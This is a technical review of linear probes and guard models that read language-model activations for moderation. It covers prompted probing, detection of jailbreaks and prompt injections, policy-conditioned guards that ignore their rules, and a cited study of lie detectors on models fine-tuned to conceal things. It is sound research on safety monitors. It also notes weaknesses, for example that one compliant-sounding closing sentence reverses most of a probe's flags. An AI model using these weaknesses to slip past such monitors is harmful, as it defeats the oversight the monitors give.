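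This learning curve is weaker evidence about new categories than it looks. Training on ten pairs from a domain gave 0.939, while a direction from a different domain gave 0.943 without any pairs from the tested domain. The probe could have learned from the ten pairs what violations look like in general, rather than anything specific to the domain.

The eleven-dataset pool is a harder test. The table shows the mean AUROC on an unseen dataset for different amounts of training data from the other ten.

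| Labelled pairs used to fit the direction | Mean AUROC on the unseen dataset |
| --- | --- |
| 10 in total | 0.556 |
| 20 in total | 0.615 |
| 10 from each source (about 100 in total) | 0.707 |
| Whole training pool | 0.728 |

The 0.728 in the transfer results comes from the whole pool of pairs. Ten pairs per source do slightly worse, and ten pairs in total do no better than a random direction.

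Labels from the target dataset itself raised the mean AUROC to 0.849. AUROC rose by 0.23 on TRIDENT's law questions and by 0.19 on OmniCompliance, but didn't rise on TRIDENT's medical questions or on BeaverTails. Moderators could therefore label a small test set before deciding whether to collect a larger one for training.

A few labels can be enough even when the old detector performs near chance on the new category. GradSafe, a detector that compares the gradients produced by different texts, had an AUROC of 0.564 on OmniCompliance when it used harmful prompts as its reference. Its AUROC rose to 0.908 when Sadhu and colleagues used sixteen compliance pairs instead. GradSafe isn't a linear probe, but it also works without training a classifier.

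The method needs more labelled pairs than those used to fit a direction. Sadhu and colleagues set aside 20% of each domain's pairs to choose a layer and another 20% to choose a threshold. Reusing one layer for all domains lowered AUROC by less than 0.01, so moderators could probably skip choosing a layer when they add a category. They would still need to set a threshold. Using ten pairs to set it gave an F1 of 0.871, compared with 0.895 using all the available data.

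Those figures are for balanced data. Ten permitted texts are too few to tell whether a threshold flags 1% of permitted posts or 5%. Collecting the violations can also take the most work. If one post in 10,000 offers painkillers, a moderator would have to read about 100,000 random posts to find ten.

### Sorting requests by intent

Intent classification means identifying the kind of task a user wants done, not whether the user means harm. A chatbot provider might use it to send maths questions to one model and coding questions to another. It is a useful comparison because detecting wrongdoing in general doesn't help with it.

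Chen and colleagues compared several small classifiers on the activations of seven frozen language models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. The classifiers included a linear probe on the average last-layer activation and small neural networks. They also tested two methods that compute statistics for each class without training a classifier. The tasks included telling apart general text, maths and code, and identifying programming languages, human languages and fields of mathematics.

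Trained and untrained methods both distinguished text, maths and code about as well as the benchmark allows. Trained classifiers usually did better on finer distinctions, such as Java versus Python. The untrained methods gave better estimates of uncertainty when a prompt mixed two intents, and were usually more stable when Chen and colleagues rephrased prompts to include misleading content. A classifier can therefore be more accurate on clean examples but easier to mislead, much as word cues mislead probes for harm.

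The methods also differ in what it takes to add an intent. VecStat, the more detailed of the two untrained methods, stores the average and variance of each number in the activation for each class, and assigns a prompt to the class with the most similar statistics. To add "translation" as an intent, an operator computes these statistics for some translation requests, without changing those of the other classes. A trained classifier normally needs retraining, because it learned to separate the old classes without any examples of translation requests.

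The lighter method, NormStat, keeps only the average length of the activation vectors and how much that length varies. It doesn't need more examples as the number of activation dimensions grows, but it cannot separate two intents whose activations differ in direction but not in length.

### Requests outside every known intent

An intent classifier must also handle requests that fit none of its categories (called out-of-scope requests). The usual classifier converts its scores into probabilities that add up to 1 across the known intents, so it has no output for "none of these".

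Low confidence isn't a reliable warning of an unfamiliar request either. If an activation gives scores of 2 and 0 in a linear classifier with two intents and no offsets, the classifier assigns a probability of 88% to the higher-scoring intent. An unfamiliar request whose activation points in the same direction but is twice as long is further from the known examples, yet it gets scores of 4 and 0 and a probability of 98%.

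There are several ways to add a rejection step:

- *Intent Recognition and Out-of-Scope Detection using LLMs in Multi-party Conversations* (2025) describes a BERT model fine-tuned on ten examples per intent, with no out-of-scope examples. It measures the spread among five outputs for each request and uses this uncertainty to detect requests outside the known intents.
- *DROID* (2025) combines two sentence encoders, one general and one adapted to the domain, with a small classifier. Its training data include general text from outside the domain and artificial outliers.
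- *A Multi-cluster Boundary Learning Method for Out-of-Scope Intent Detection via MiniLM Embedding* (2026) puts a separate gate before the intent classifier. The gate only decides whether a request belongs to the known intents at all, so a lightweight model is sufficient.

None of these reads the activations of a chatbot that is already processing the request, so their accuracy would be weak evidence of a probe's accuracy. But the separate gate is easy to use with a probe. A provider could model where the activations of familiar requests lie, set aside requests whose activations are far from them, and let an ordinary probe classify the rest.

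For content moderation, such a gate could alert moderators when users start posting something new, but it couldn't determine whether the new posts are allowed. A flight-booking chatbot can reject every request outside its list of intents, but a forum has no such list of permitted posts, and the first post about beekeeping may look as unfamiliar as the first offer of painkillers. Painkiller offers that were already common before a ban wouldn't look unfamiliar, because only the rule about them has changed.

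## Tests that name the rule in the prompt

An ordinary probe gets no information about the forum's new ban on painkillers, but the language model it reads from can. Moderators could attach a question to each post, such as "Does this post offer prescription drugs for sale?", before the model processes it. In full, prompted probing has four steps:

1. Put the text into a template with a question that names the category.
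2. Run the language model on the result, up to the point where its answer would begin.
3. Read the activation of the last token at one layer.
4. Apply a linear probe trained on labelled texts in the same template.

*Representation Engineering* (2023) used an early version of naming the rule in the prompt. Its template told the model to consider the amount of some concept in a text, and ended with an unfinished sentence such as "The amount of happiness is". The model's next word should be the amount, so the last token's activation should contain information about it.

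### Two templates and their costs

Tillman and Mossing of OpenAI tested two templates. Both copy the conversation into a new message as plain text, include an instruction to answer yes or no, and end with a question like "Does the passage contain violence?" Only one also includes the category before the passage.

| Template | Order | Processing for N categories |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Prefix and suffix | instruction naming the category, passage, question | N passes over everything |
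| Suffix only | passage, instruction naming the category, question | 1 pass over the passage, N passes over a short suffix |

For N categories, a passage of T tokens and q tokens of instructions per category, the model processes N(T + q) tokens with the first template and T + Nq with the second. With 20 categories, a 1,000-token passage and 40 tokens of instructions per category, the totals are 20,800 and 1,800. With a single category, the totals are equal.

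Even the suffix-only template makes the model process the conversation twice, once to reply and once as plain text inside the template. David and Fomin (2026), in *Prompted to Discriminate*, avoid the second pass. They append a 29-token suffix directly after the user's message, reuse the model's stored computations for everything before it, read the activation, and delete the suffix before the model replies. Twenty such suffixes would add 580 tokens. Because this method runs before the model replies, it can't check the reply, whereas Tillman and Mossing's templates can include it.

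### Harassment and violence in GPT-4o

Tillman and Mossing used activations from a snapshot of GPT-4o. Their moderation data was 2,610 passages that experts had labelled for several categories of restricted content. They trained separate probes for harassment and violence. They also tested whether a probe could detect wrong answers to factual questions or classify the sentiment of film reviews.

They compared the prompted probe with a plain probe on the last token and with the model's direct answer. For the direct answer, they subtracted the model's score for "No" as the next word from its score for "Yes", which gives a ranking without labelled examples.

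The prompted probe did better than the plain one, especially with few training examples. The model's direct answers were hard to beat, but both kinds of probe could do better with enough training data. Every kind of probe was much better than asking the model at spotting wrong answers to factual questions. Adding between 1 and 32 labelled examples to the prompt didn't improve the model's direct answers, and on the moderation data more examples tended to make them worse.

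Small differences in these results don't mean much. The harassment test set had 149 positive and 373 negative passages, and an AUROC of about 0.90 on a set of that size has a standard error of nearly 0.02.

Tillman and Mossing also tested two shifts in the data, from English to other languages and between single messages and longer conversations, each on two categories. In all four comparisons, among probes that did equally well on familiar data, the prompted probe did at least as well as the plain one on unfamiliar data. The definitions stayed the same, so these comparisons don't test a change of rule.

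The prompt named only the category, while the experts' labels reflected OpenAI's definition of it. In one of the paper's examples, a user requests a story in which one wizard stabs another, and the assistant refuses. Whether that passage "contains violence" depends on the definition. The model's direct answer has to rely on its own concept of violence, but a probe can learn OpenAI's definition from the labels, which may be part of why more labels helped. If OpenAI changed its definition, the question in the prompt would stay the same, but the probe would need new labels.

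Direct answers could probably do better than this comparison shows. Tillman and Mossing put little effort into wording the question and didn't let the model reason before answering, which they think could matter most when the task involves a complicated rubric. They also report anecdotally that a much smaller model fine-tuned for moderation on a larger dataset did as well as their best methods or slightly better.

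### What the question may be doing

A question could help by making the model assess whether the passage fits the named category. It could also help by making the model collect information already spread over the passage's tokens and put it where the probe reads. Tillman and Mossing favour something like the second explanation, and two of their results fit it.

Naming the category before the passage improved the probe only slightly. This order should help if the model needs the category to interpret the text, but harassment and violence are familiar concepts that a model may represent anyway. The order could matter more for a rule like "licensed dealers may sell, but only locally".

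Tillman and Mossing also tested a probe that received no question. They converted every token's activation into sparse autoencoder features and took each feature's maximum over the passage. With plenty of training data, this did about as well as prompted probing. Combining the two methods brought no substantial further gain, as expected if both mainly collect the same information. The sparse autoencoder version was less reliable on new data, doing worse than the plain probe in two of the four comparisons.

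### Varying one part of the suffix at a time

David and Fomin tested which part of the question matters. They wrote seven suffixes of controlled length that all began with "CRITICAL REMINDER". One added an unrelated fact about the ocean. Another told the model to read the message carefully. The most complete version told it to begin its response by classifying the input as malicious or benign, and a nearly identical suffix used the meaningless labels A and B instead.

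David and Fomin used Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3.5-9B and Gemma-4-12B, with 13 datasets of jailbreaks, prompt injections, harmful requests and ordinary chat. As in Fomin's earlier study, they tested on datasets left out of training. For each of the nine datasets that contain malicious prompts, they ranked those prompts against the same pool of benign prompts. This gives an AUROC even for a dataset with no benign prompts of its own.

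The table shows the average change in AUROC, in points, compared with a probe that reads the end of the user's message without any suffix.

| Suffix | Llama | Qwen | Gemma |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Unrelated fact about the ocean | −0.14 | +0.07 | +1.29 |
| Read the message carefully | −0.44 | +0.76 | +0.61 |
| Make a decision, with no answer format | +2.14 | −0.25 | +0.41 |
| Classify by grammar | +2.00 | +0.85 | +2.33 |
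| Classify by length | −1.56 | +1.22 | +3.09 |
| Classify as A or B | +3.61 | +1.18 | +2.71 |
| Classify as malicious or benign | +3.82 | +0.59 | +3.23 |

On Llama, the empty labels A and B produced nearly all of the gain. On Gemma, telling the model to classify the message by length improved the detection of malicious prompts almost as much as naming malice did. David and Fomin conclude that the classification format improves the ranking and that the named criterion adds nothing. But the criterion has some effect, since naming length lowered the average on Llama and naming grammar raised it.

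Their statistical test of equivalence shows only that the A/B suffix and the malicious/benign suffix differ by less than 2 points on Llama and Gemma, which is a loose bound when the gains are only 3 to 4 points. The measured differences were much smaller, at 0.2 points on Llama and 0.5 on Gemma.

The results also varied a lot between datasets. On Llama, the instruction to read carefully raised AUROC from 80.0 to 88.7 on one set of prompt injections and from 80.9 to 88.4 on HarmBench. But it lowered AUROC from 82.8 to 63.4 on Mosscap, the password-extraction dataset, which eliminated the average gain. On the other eight datasets, that instruction raised average AUROC by 1.9 points and naming malicious and benign raised it by 4.2, so a suffix that didn't mention classification produced nearly half the gain of one that named the classes.

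David and Fomin consider a neutral suffix the fairer baseline, because any suffix moves the probe to a different token. Classification suffixes beat the neutral one in 38 of 52 comparisons. On Qwen, the malicious/benign suffix beat it on only four of nine datasets, and David and Fomin don't claim that classification itself helps that model. Qwen's AUROC was already about 94 without a suffix, which left less room for improvement. Unlike Llama, Qwen also ran with reasoning switched on.

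### Strict false-alarm rates

The named criterion mattered more when only 1% of benign prompts could be flagged. Without a suffix, the probe caught an average of 31% of malicious prompts on Llama, 30% on Qwen and 18% on Gemma. The suffixes changed these rates by the following numbers of percentage points:

| Suffix | Llama | Qwen | Gemma |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Read the message carefully | −9.1 | +4.7 | +17.3 |
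| Classify as A or B | −8.4 | +4.2 | +17.6 |
| Classify as malicious or benign | +19.6 | +4.5 | +24.2 |

On Llama, the A/B suffix raised AUROC by 3.6 points but reduced the number of attacks caught at this threshold, compared with no suffix. A suffix that named the classes beat the A/B suffix on all nine datasets, on both Llama and Gemma. David and Fomin trust the direction of this effect more than its size, because detection rates at such a strict threshold are noisy.

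This is the best evidence in either study that the content of the question affects the probe. Results at the same threshold for the grammar and length suffixes would make it more convincing, because A and B, unlike "malicious" and "benign", are meaningless as well as off-topic. David and Fomin recommend naming the real classes but keeping them broad, because criteria tailored to one benchmark did worse on other kinds of prompt. They call that finding preliminary. If it holds up, moderators who put a detailed rule in the suffix may get worse results on prompts the rule wasn't tailored to.

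### Better pooling as an alternative

All the results so far come from probes that read a single token. David and Fomin also tested four probes that pool over every token, including the suffix. Adding a suffix improved results in 110 of 120 combinations of model, layer, probe and suffix, but most of the benefit no longer depended on the suffix mentioning classification. Averaged over the four pooling methods at each model's main layer, the suffix with the unrelated fact about the ocean added 1.5 points on Llama and 2.0 on Gemma, compared with 1.9 and 2.7 for the suffix naming malicious and benign. On Qwen, the ocean suffix added 0.9 points and the malicious/benign suffix added 0.5.

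Pooling can also provide much of the benefit of appending a question. On Llama, the single-token probe scored 89.7 without a suffix and 93.6 with the malicious/benign one, while the pooling probes scored 92.0 to 93.4 without a suffix. In the bioweapons experiment by Cunningham, Peng and colleagues, a probe with an appended question performed about as well as one with a simple moving average, but used about 30 times the compute. An operator with an old last-token probe should therefore try better pooling before adding a question.

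David and Fomin's analysis of Gemma partly explains the gains. For each source of attacks, they computed the direction from benign to malicious activations. The average cosine between these directions was 0.18 without a suffix and 0.90 after a classification suffix. With the suffix, a direction computed from the other sources detected attacks in a held-out source with an AUROC of about 0.93, up from 0.74. Again, any suffix improved transfer by roughly this much. On Llama, the directions already transferred well without a suffix, with an AUROC of 0.93, so this doesn't explain why Llama's single-token probe gained even more than Gemma's.

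### Changing the wording after training

Moderators who revise a rule might want to edit the question in the prompt and keep the old probe. Studies of other concepts suggest that adding a question can greatly change the direction a probe needs to use. Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, trained probes to separate true statements from false ones, with and without the question "Is the following correct?" For simple facts, such as which country a city is in, the two probes' directions were almost perpendicular. Probes trained without the question worked unevenly on text that included it, and their performance dropped sharply at some layers.

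Rewording an existing question may do less damage. In the same study, probes trained with different evaluation questions had very similar directions. Including a question also helped probes transfer between some tasks. A probe trained on sums with two operations transferred weakly to simple facts without a question, but reached an AUROC of 0.96 with one. Adding a question didn't help in harder cases, such as counting how many of five cities are in Germany, and it can't help a probe read an answer that the model hasn't worked out.

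Noël (2026), in *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt*, found much less agreement between wordings. Noël used 36 pairs of wordings around identical tasks to compute difference-of-means directions for whether a model is being evaluated. Directions from different pairs had an average cosine of 0.37, compared with 0.9995 for directions from the same pair with different tasks.

Noël's experiment is a harsher test than prompted probing. Its two classes differ only in wording, so subtracting one class's average activation from the other's leaves mostly the effect of wording. In prompted probing, violating and permitted posts carry the same question, and the subtraction removes whatever the question adds equally to both. A new wording can still shift every score, as a new source of text can, so the old threshold may no longer fit.

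### Whether the probe uses the question

A prompted probe is still a fixed classifier if the question in the prompt stays the same, so it can't match two rules on content where they disagree. It could follow a new rule only if someone changed the question and the probe's old weights still classified content correctly.

Suppose the forum's probe was trained with the question "Does this post offer a firearm for sale?" in the prompt, and the moderators now add "by anyone other than a licensed dealer". If the probe reads a direction that represents the model's answer to the question, post C from the licensed dealer should now get a low score. But the probe could instead read a direction that represents whether the post offers a gun for sale, since that predicted the old training labels equally well. In that case, it would still flag post C.

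The A/B and length suffixes show that a question can improve a probe even if the probe doesn't read the answer. "Classify as A or B" has no correct answer, and a message's length only weakly indicates whether it is malicious. The probe still improved because David and Fomin trained it on malicious and benign labels for each suffix, so it learned to detect whatever predicted those labels at the new position.

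Naming the right concept in a question doesn't ensure that the probe detects that concept. In *Did you lie?*, Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) trained a probe on transcripts that included a follow-up question about lying, and compared it with another probe and a classifier based on output probabilities. When a prompt told the model to lie, the three detectors had median balanced accuracies of 0.81 to 0.85, where 0.5 is chance. On models fine-tuned to conceal something, these fell to between 0.50 and 0.65. The probe with the follow-up question did best of the three, but it still lost much of its accuracy when the lies came from fine-tuning instead of a prompt.

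Neither moderation study could have detected a probe that ignores the rule. Tillman and Mossing trained one probe per category, and David and Fomin trained every probe to detect malicious prompts. Neither pair replaced the rule with its opposite and checked the verdict, as Sadhu and colleagues did. Another useful experiment would be to train one probe on many questions, with labels that match each one, and test it on questions left out of training.

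Tillman and Mossing's direct-answer baseline asks a language model a question and compares its scores for "Yes" and "No". The model computes each score by multiplying its normalised final activation by a fixed vector for that word. Subtracting one score from the other therefore amounts to applying a linear probe whose weights come from the model's own training and stay the same for every question. Moderators can give it a new rule without collecting any labels, although that doesn't guarantee that the answer will depend on the rule. A probe trained for one category can beat it given enough examples, but moderators don't have those examples on the day they write a new rule.

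## Tests that change the rule and keep the text

In David and Fomin's experiments, adding a question improved a probe even when the question had no right answer. A better score on a fixed topic therefore doesn't show that a probe uses the rule in its prompt. A counterfactual rule test checks whether it does by keeping the text the same, changing the rule, and seeing whether the verdict changes when it should. The forum's moderators could run one by scoring post C, the licensed dealer's offer, with and without the exception for dealers in the prompt.

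Sadhu and colleagues ran such tests on their own probe and on several guard models. Nearly all the detectors failed, but some of the tests give much stronger evidence than others that the detectors ignore the rule. In the weakest test, the detectors could get the right answer without using the rule.

### Deleting, shuffling and replacing the rule

Sadhu and colleagues fitted their difference-of-means probe to OmniCompliance's pairs of rules and scenarios, then refitted it to altered versions. They deleted the rule or replaced it with one from another case, either in the same domain or in a different one. As a control, they kept the rule and deleted the scenario.

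| Version of the cases | Probe, mean AUROC over 20 domains | Bag of words |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Correct rule and scenario | 0.952 | 0.896 |
| Scenario only | 0.955 | 0.931 |
| Rule from another case in the same domain | 0.955 | – |
| Rule from a different domain | 0.955 | – |
| Rule only | 0.563 | 0.588 |

Deleting or replacing the rule didn't significantly lower the probe's AUROC in any of the 20 domains, while deleting the scenario lowered it in 19. The bag-of-words classifier improved without the rule, probably because the rule's vocabulary was mostly noise.

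These results are for a 1-billion-parameter Llama model. On four models with 3 to 8 billion parameters, deleting the rule lowered mean AUROC by at most 0.0035, with significant drops in no more than two domains. Deleting the rule also made almost no difference on TRIDENT's professional codes. Fine-tuning a model to give compliance verdicts raised its accuracy from 0.67 to 0.93, but a probe on its activations still did just as well without the rule.

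The simplest explanation is that the answers can be guessed from the scenarios alone. Someone who reads that a hospital posted its patients' records online can guess that this broke a rule without seeing the rule. A probe trained on such cases gains little from the rule, even if the language model has computed whether the rule and the scenario match.

Because the experiment refits the probe for each version, it measures how well a probe can do without the rule, but it doesn't show whether the original probe's scores depended on the rule.

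Testing on held-out rules doesn't solve the problem either. When Sadhu and colleagues restricted the test to cases whose rules didn't appear in the training data, AUROC was 0.962, compared with 0.956 on all the cases. A probe that ignores rules altogether could score this high, so the result doesn't show that their probe can apply new rules.

### The same scenario under opposite rules

In the next experiment, Sadhu and colleagues built 208 pairs in which the same real scenario appears once with a rule that permits the conduct and once with a rule that prohibits it. They then applied the existing probe without refitting it.

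The original direction had an AUROC of 0.502, although a probe at the same layer had an AUROC of 0.964 on OmniCompliance. It scored the prohibited version as worse in 58.7% of pairs, so the rule had only a slight effect. On two 8-billion-parameter models, AUROC was 0.504 and 0.489. Unlike the deletion experiment, this test gives direct evidence that the original direction barely responds to the rule.

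Probes fitted to the pairs did much better. Logistic regression reached 0.874 on the 1-billion-parameter model and 0.943 on Llama-3.1-8B. But every permissive rule in this dataset goes with the label "compliant", so a probe can succeed by recognising permissive rules and ignoring the scenario. A baseline that used simple cues in the rules had an AUROC of 0.71. The higher scores might mean that the probes compared the rule with the scenario, or just that activations represent permissiveness better than those cues do.

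The pairs may also be less clear-cut than intended. A Llama-3.1-8B judge had a within-pair accuracy of 86.5%, but GPT-4o scored 46%, Gemini 2.5 Flash 26% and Claude Haiku 4.5 23% when they received the same prompts without an example. Sadhu and colleagues point out that Llama may have exploited the permissive wording more, in which case its higher score isn't evidence that it follows rules better.

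### Crossing two rules with two scenarios

The crossed benchmark removes this cue by reversing the labels of the two scenarios when the rule changes. One set concerns banks that apply simplified checks to dormant accounts:

| Rule | Dormant retail account, $2,500 | Dormant institutional account, $2,500 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Simplified checks allowed below $1,000 for retail accounts and $5,000 for institutional accounts | violation | permitted |
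| Simplified checks allowed below $5,000 for retail accounts and $1,000 for institutional accounts | permitted | violation |

There are 200 templates like this, 25 in each of eight domains. Each has two rules with the same pair of limits assigned to opposite categories, and two scenarios that differ only in category. The number in the scenarios always lies between the limits. Pairing each template's two rules with its two scenarios gives 800 rows. A program computes the labels by comparing the numbers, so they don't depend on anyone's judgement.

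A bag-of-words classifier trained on the rules, the scenarios or both had an AUROC of exactly 0.500. Sadhu and colleagues also inspected 45 of the 200 sets by hand and found four cosmetic errors but no faulty constructions.

To get a row right, a detector has to identify the type of account, find the limit for that type in the rule, and compare the balance with that limit. An additive score cannot get all four rows of a set right, as the four-cell proof shows.

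| Detector | AUROC | Sets with all four verdicts right |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Bag of words | 0.500 | 0% |
| Existing probe, three models | 0.50–0.54 | 0–3.5% |
| Best probe refitted to the benchmark | 0.670 | 11.0% |
| Llama Guard 3 and Qwen3Guard | 0.50–0.52 | 0–0.5% |
| Latent Policy Guardrail, with the rule as its policy | 0.535 | 1.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B as judge, one-token answer | 0.507 | 0% |
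| The same judge, reasoning step by step | 0.849 | 74.4% |

The existing probe had an AUROC of 0.952 on OmniCompliance with the smallest model, but 0.501 on this test. Latent Policy Guardrail, a policy-conditioned guard, fell from 0.943 to 0.535. Llama Guard 3 and Qwen3Guard also failed, but they use fixed taxonomies, so their failure isn't evidence about guards that receive the rule.

Random guessing would get all four verdicts right in 1 set out of 16, or about 12 of the 200. The detectors at 0% did worse than this because their verdicts weren't random. A detector that looks only at the scenario, for instance, gets exactly two of the four rows right in every set. (A detector that flags everything also gets two right, so the percentage of complete sets is only informative alongside AUROC.)

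Refitting a probe to the crossed data is a fairer test of whether the activations contain the comparison. On the 1-billion-parameter model, three kinds of classifier scored between 0.501 and 0.507. On Llama-3.1-8B, logistic regression reached 0.616 and got 7% of sets right. A small neural network on Qwen3-8B's activations did best, getting 22 sets right. The confidence interval for its success rate is 7.4% to 16.1%, and the lower end is slightly above the 6.25% expected from guessing.

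The one-token judge used the same Llama-3.1-8B model and did about as well as chance. The probe refitted to that model's activations did somewhat better, so the activations may have contained a little information about the answer that didn't affect the judge's verdict. Reasoning step by step, which lets the model write down the account type and the limit before comparing them, raised AUROC to 0.849.

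Sadhu and colleagues also tried to force their probe to use the rule. They built its direction from contrasts in which the rule varied, and removed the component along the model's refusal direction. On OmniCompliance, this probe had an AUROC of 0.605. It did worse than random directions selected the same way in 19 of 20 domains, and deleting the rule still made no difference.

### Removing a rule from a guard's policy

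Rule blindness is more serious in policy-conditioned guards, whose purpose is to follow a supplied policy. In *LPG*, Li, Zhao and Xiao (2026) tested three such guards on texts that violated a rule in a list. They removed only the violated rule, which made each text permissible, and counted how often the verdict changed to "safe".

| Detector | Verdict changed to "safe" |
| --- | --- |
| Qwen3-4B, a general-purpose model | 64% |
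| Qwen3-4B with thinking | 82% |
| DynaGuard-8B, a specialised policy guard | 36% |

DynaGuard, the specialised guard, did worst. When Li and colleagues removed the entire policy instead of a single rule, all three detectors mostly defaulted to "safe". DynaGuard therefore responds to the presence of a policy, but it often gives the same verdict after the one rule that justified it is removed. Any list of rules may prompt it to flag objectionable content, whether or not a rule covers that content.

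The percentages are hard to compare directly because the detectors started from different verdicts. With the full policy, Qwen3-4B had an F1 of 26.9 and DynaGuard-8B had 56.6, so Qwen3-4B probably had fewer correct flags to withdraw. Its 64% may partly reflect which violations it had flagged.

Li and colleagues also reordered the rules, which shouldn't affect any verdict. DynaGuard-8B's accuracy fell from 81.7% to 74.2%. The average consistency of verdicts across orderings was 87% for DynaGuard, 80% for Qwen3-4B and 89% for Qwen3-4B with thinking. Qwen3-4B did better on both tests with thinking than without it, but took an average of 8.4 seconds per text instead of 0.24.

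### Latent Policy Guardrail

Li and colleagues designed Latent Policy Guardrail (LPG) to get some of the benefit of reasoning with less computation. An ordinary reasoning model writes out its reasoning in words, which become part of its input. LPG instead feeds a transformed version of its last activation back in as the next input. It does this ten times, four to analyse the user's intent and six to analyse the policy, and then writes a short verdict such as "unsafe, policy 3".

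During training, a teacher model writes out its reasoning in full, and LPG learns to match the teacher's activations at the point where the verdict begins and at the end of each stage. The 40,000 training examples use varied policy lists so that LPG can't rely on memorised rules or their order. LPG takes about 0.75 seconds per text.

LPG averaged 84.5% accuracy on two policy benchmarks, compared with 76.7% for DynaGuard-8B. But most of this lead came from one benchmark. On the other, which included reordered lists and examples with the violated rule removed, LPG scored 72.2% and DynaGuard-8B 71.8%.

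Sadhu and colleagues ran a counterfactual test on LPG using 200 violations from the crossed benchmark. Each policy list contained the violated rule and four irrelevant ones. LPG flagged 182 of the 200 violations, and the researchers then changed the policy for those 182:

| Change to the policy | Correct response | Verdicts that changed to "safe" |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Remove the violated rule | change to "safe" | 44.5% |
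| Remove every rule | change to "safe" | 44.5% |
| Replace the violated rule with its permissive counterpart | change to "safe" | 7.1% |
| Add more irrelevant rules | stay "unsafe" | 2.7% |

The permissive counterpart is the other rule from the same set, with the limits swapped. The 7.1% corresponds to 13 verdicts, so LPG flagged at least 169 of the 200 scenarios (84.5%) even when the rule allowed them. Its 91% detection rate is therefore misleading on its own.

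LPG correctly identified the position of the relevant rule 91% to 95% of the time, but it mostly failed to apply the rule. A rule about dormant accounts is easy to find when the scenario mentions a dormant account, but harder to apply. A correct citation in a verdict such as "unsafe, policy 3" is therefore poor evidence that the guard checked the text against policy 3.

The two kinds of change may expose different weaknesses. Swapping the limits leaves nearly every word of the rule unchanged, so LPG could fail that test because it is bad at comparing numbers. When the rule is removed, LPG doesn't need to do any arithmetic, yet it kept more than half its flags with no policy left to violate.

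LPG's results on DynaBench, a benchmark of conversations with written policies, look even worse but are less informative. Its AUROC was 0.681 with the correct policy, 0.687 with an unrelated one and 0.913 with none. Sadhu and colleagues attribute this mainly to LPG's 1,024-token limit, because a long policy displaces part of the conversation.

*SingGuard* (2026), which presents a guard for text and images, also found that putting a new policy in the prompt doesn't ensure that the verdict adapts to it. The paper trains the guard on the same content under different policies and recomputes the label each time. Some examples add an exemption, widen a rule or change its priority, so a guard that always gives the same content the same verdict will misclassify some training examples.

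### How far the finding generalises

The broad claim of rule blindness rests heavily on one preprint. Sadhu and colleagues cite Schwarz's study of harmful requests as an independent report of the same pattern in probes. But Schwarz compared different requests on the same topic without changing the rule, so the study shows that a probe can miss important differences between texts, which is a related but different problem. Li and colleagues' tests of policy guards are closer to independent confirmation.

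The models were also small. Most of the probe experiments used a 1-billion-parameter model, and the crossed benchmark used probes on models with at most 8 billion. With the same kind of classifier on two Llama models, AUROC rose from 0.507 at 1 billion parameters to 0.616 at 8 billion. Two models are too few to establish a trend, but the increase makes it risky to assume that a much larger model would also fail. Sadhu and colleagues ran their ordinary detection test on models with 70 and 72 billion parameters, but they didn't run the crossed test on them.

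The crossed benchmark requires a numerical comparison for every label, but many moderation rules don't involve one. To apply "no firearm sales except by licensed dealers", a model has to notice the exception and the seller's licence, but it doesn't have to look up a limit and compare it with a balance. A small model might be able to apply the firearm rule in a single pass but fail at the numerical comparison. The low scores on the crossed benchmark therefore don't measure how well probes would follow simpler rules.

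Some of the existing probe's insensitivity to the rule could also come from its token position. It uses the last token, which normally belongs to the scenario, and evidently depends a lot on how the text ends. It does much worse if the text ends with the rule. Adding one sentence in a compliant tone to the end of a text reversed 72.4% of the probe's correct flags, while an opposing sentence at the beginning had almost no effect. The same added ending reversed only 3.4% of the bag-of-words classifier's correct flags.

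The refitted probes on the 1-billion-parameter model also used a layer that the researchers had chosen for OmniCompliance. That layer was good for separating scenarios that sound like violations from ones that don't, but a comparison between the rule and the scenario might be easier to read from another layer.

The result for step-by-step reasoning comes from a sample of 40 sets, with one prompt and one random seed. The reported success rate is 74.4%, with a confidence interval of 59% to 85%. That rate matches 29 successes out of 39, so the calculation may have left out one set. The reasoning judge also used more computation than the one-token judge, and nobody gave the fast detectors a comparable amount. The result shows that the benchmark is solvable, but a detector may not need written reasoning to solve it.

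### What activations can encode about an instruction

Activations do contain some information about the supplied rule. In a control experiment by Sadhu and colleagues, a probe scored 0.90 at detecting whether a rule was on the same topic as the scenario, but that information was unrelated to whether the scenario violated the rule. *Large Language Models Encode Semantics and Alignment in Linearly Separable Representations* (2025) found that a linear classifier could separate activations for the same questions with and without an instruction to reason step by step. This shows that an instruction changes the activations, but not that they record whether a text satisfies it.

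The strongest evidence that a linear probe can read a relation comes from a simpler task. In *Legible Failures*, Ravulapalli, Chadha and Hari (2026) gave language models a list that paired eight names with eight tasks, followed by 64 random tokens and a question about which task went with one of the names. The pairings changed randomly on every trial, so a name alone gave no information about its task. They trained a linear probe to read the correct task from the activation at the end of the question.

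The next test kept the list the same and changed only the name in the question. A probe that only detected which tasks were in the list, or which came last, would be right one time in eight. The probe's accuracy ranged from 11% to 98% across 16 models and averaged about 50%. In a repeat on four models, with four pairs and no random tokens, the probe gave the new name's task 73% to 87% of the time and the old name's task at most 13% of the time.

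With two names and two tasks, this has the same structure as the crossed benchmark. The list assigns cleaning to Ann and cooking to Bob, or the reverse, and the question is about Ann or Bob. "Cleaning" is the answer in exactly two of the four combinations, and neither the list nor the name predicts it alone. If the activation were the sum of one part that depended on the list and another that depended on the question, a linear probe couldn't identify those two combinations. The language models must therefore have combined the list and the question nonadditively before the probe read the activation.

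The language models sometimes gave the wrong task when the probe identified the right one. Among 14 models with enough errors to measure, the probe was right on about 32% of the models' errors, compared with 12.5% for picking a listed task at random. Ravulapalli and colleagues also shifted the activations towards the task the probe had identified, without using the correct answers. This raised accuracy by an average of 17 percentage points on eight models, so the task information in the activations could influence the output.

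These results show that a linear probe can follow a changing context in at least some cases. But retrieving a pairing is only part of applying a rule. In the bank example, retrieval corresponds to finding the limit for retail accounts, and the detector still has to compare that limit with the balance. A moderation rule may also describe its conditions in words that don't appear in the text.

There is also evidence that activations contain information about which instruction a model will follow. *How Language Models Choose Sides* (2026) tried to predict this from activations on prompts with conflicting instructions. The best linear direction reached 0.97, compared with a balanced accuracy of 0.80 for a classifier that used only the types of instruction and the direction of the conflict. This probe predicts the model's own behaviour, whereas a content filter judges whether someone else's text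 obeys a rule.

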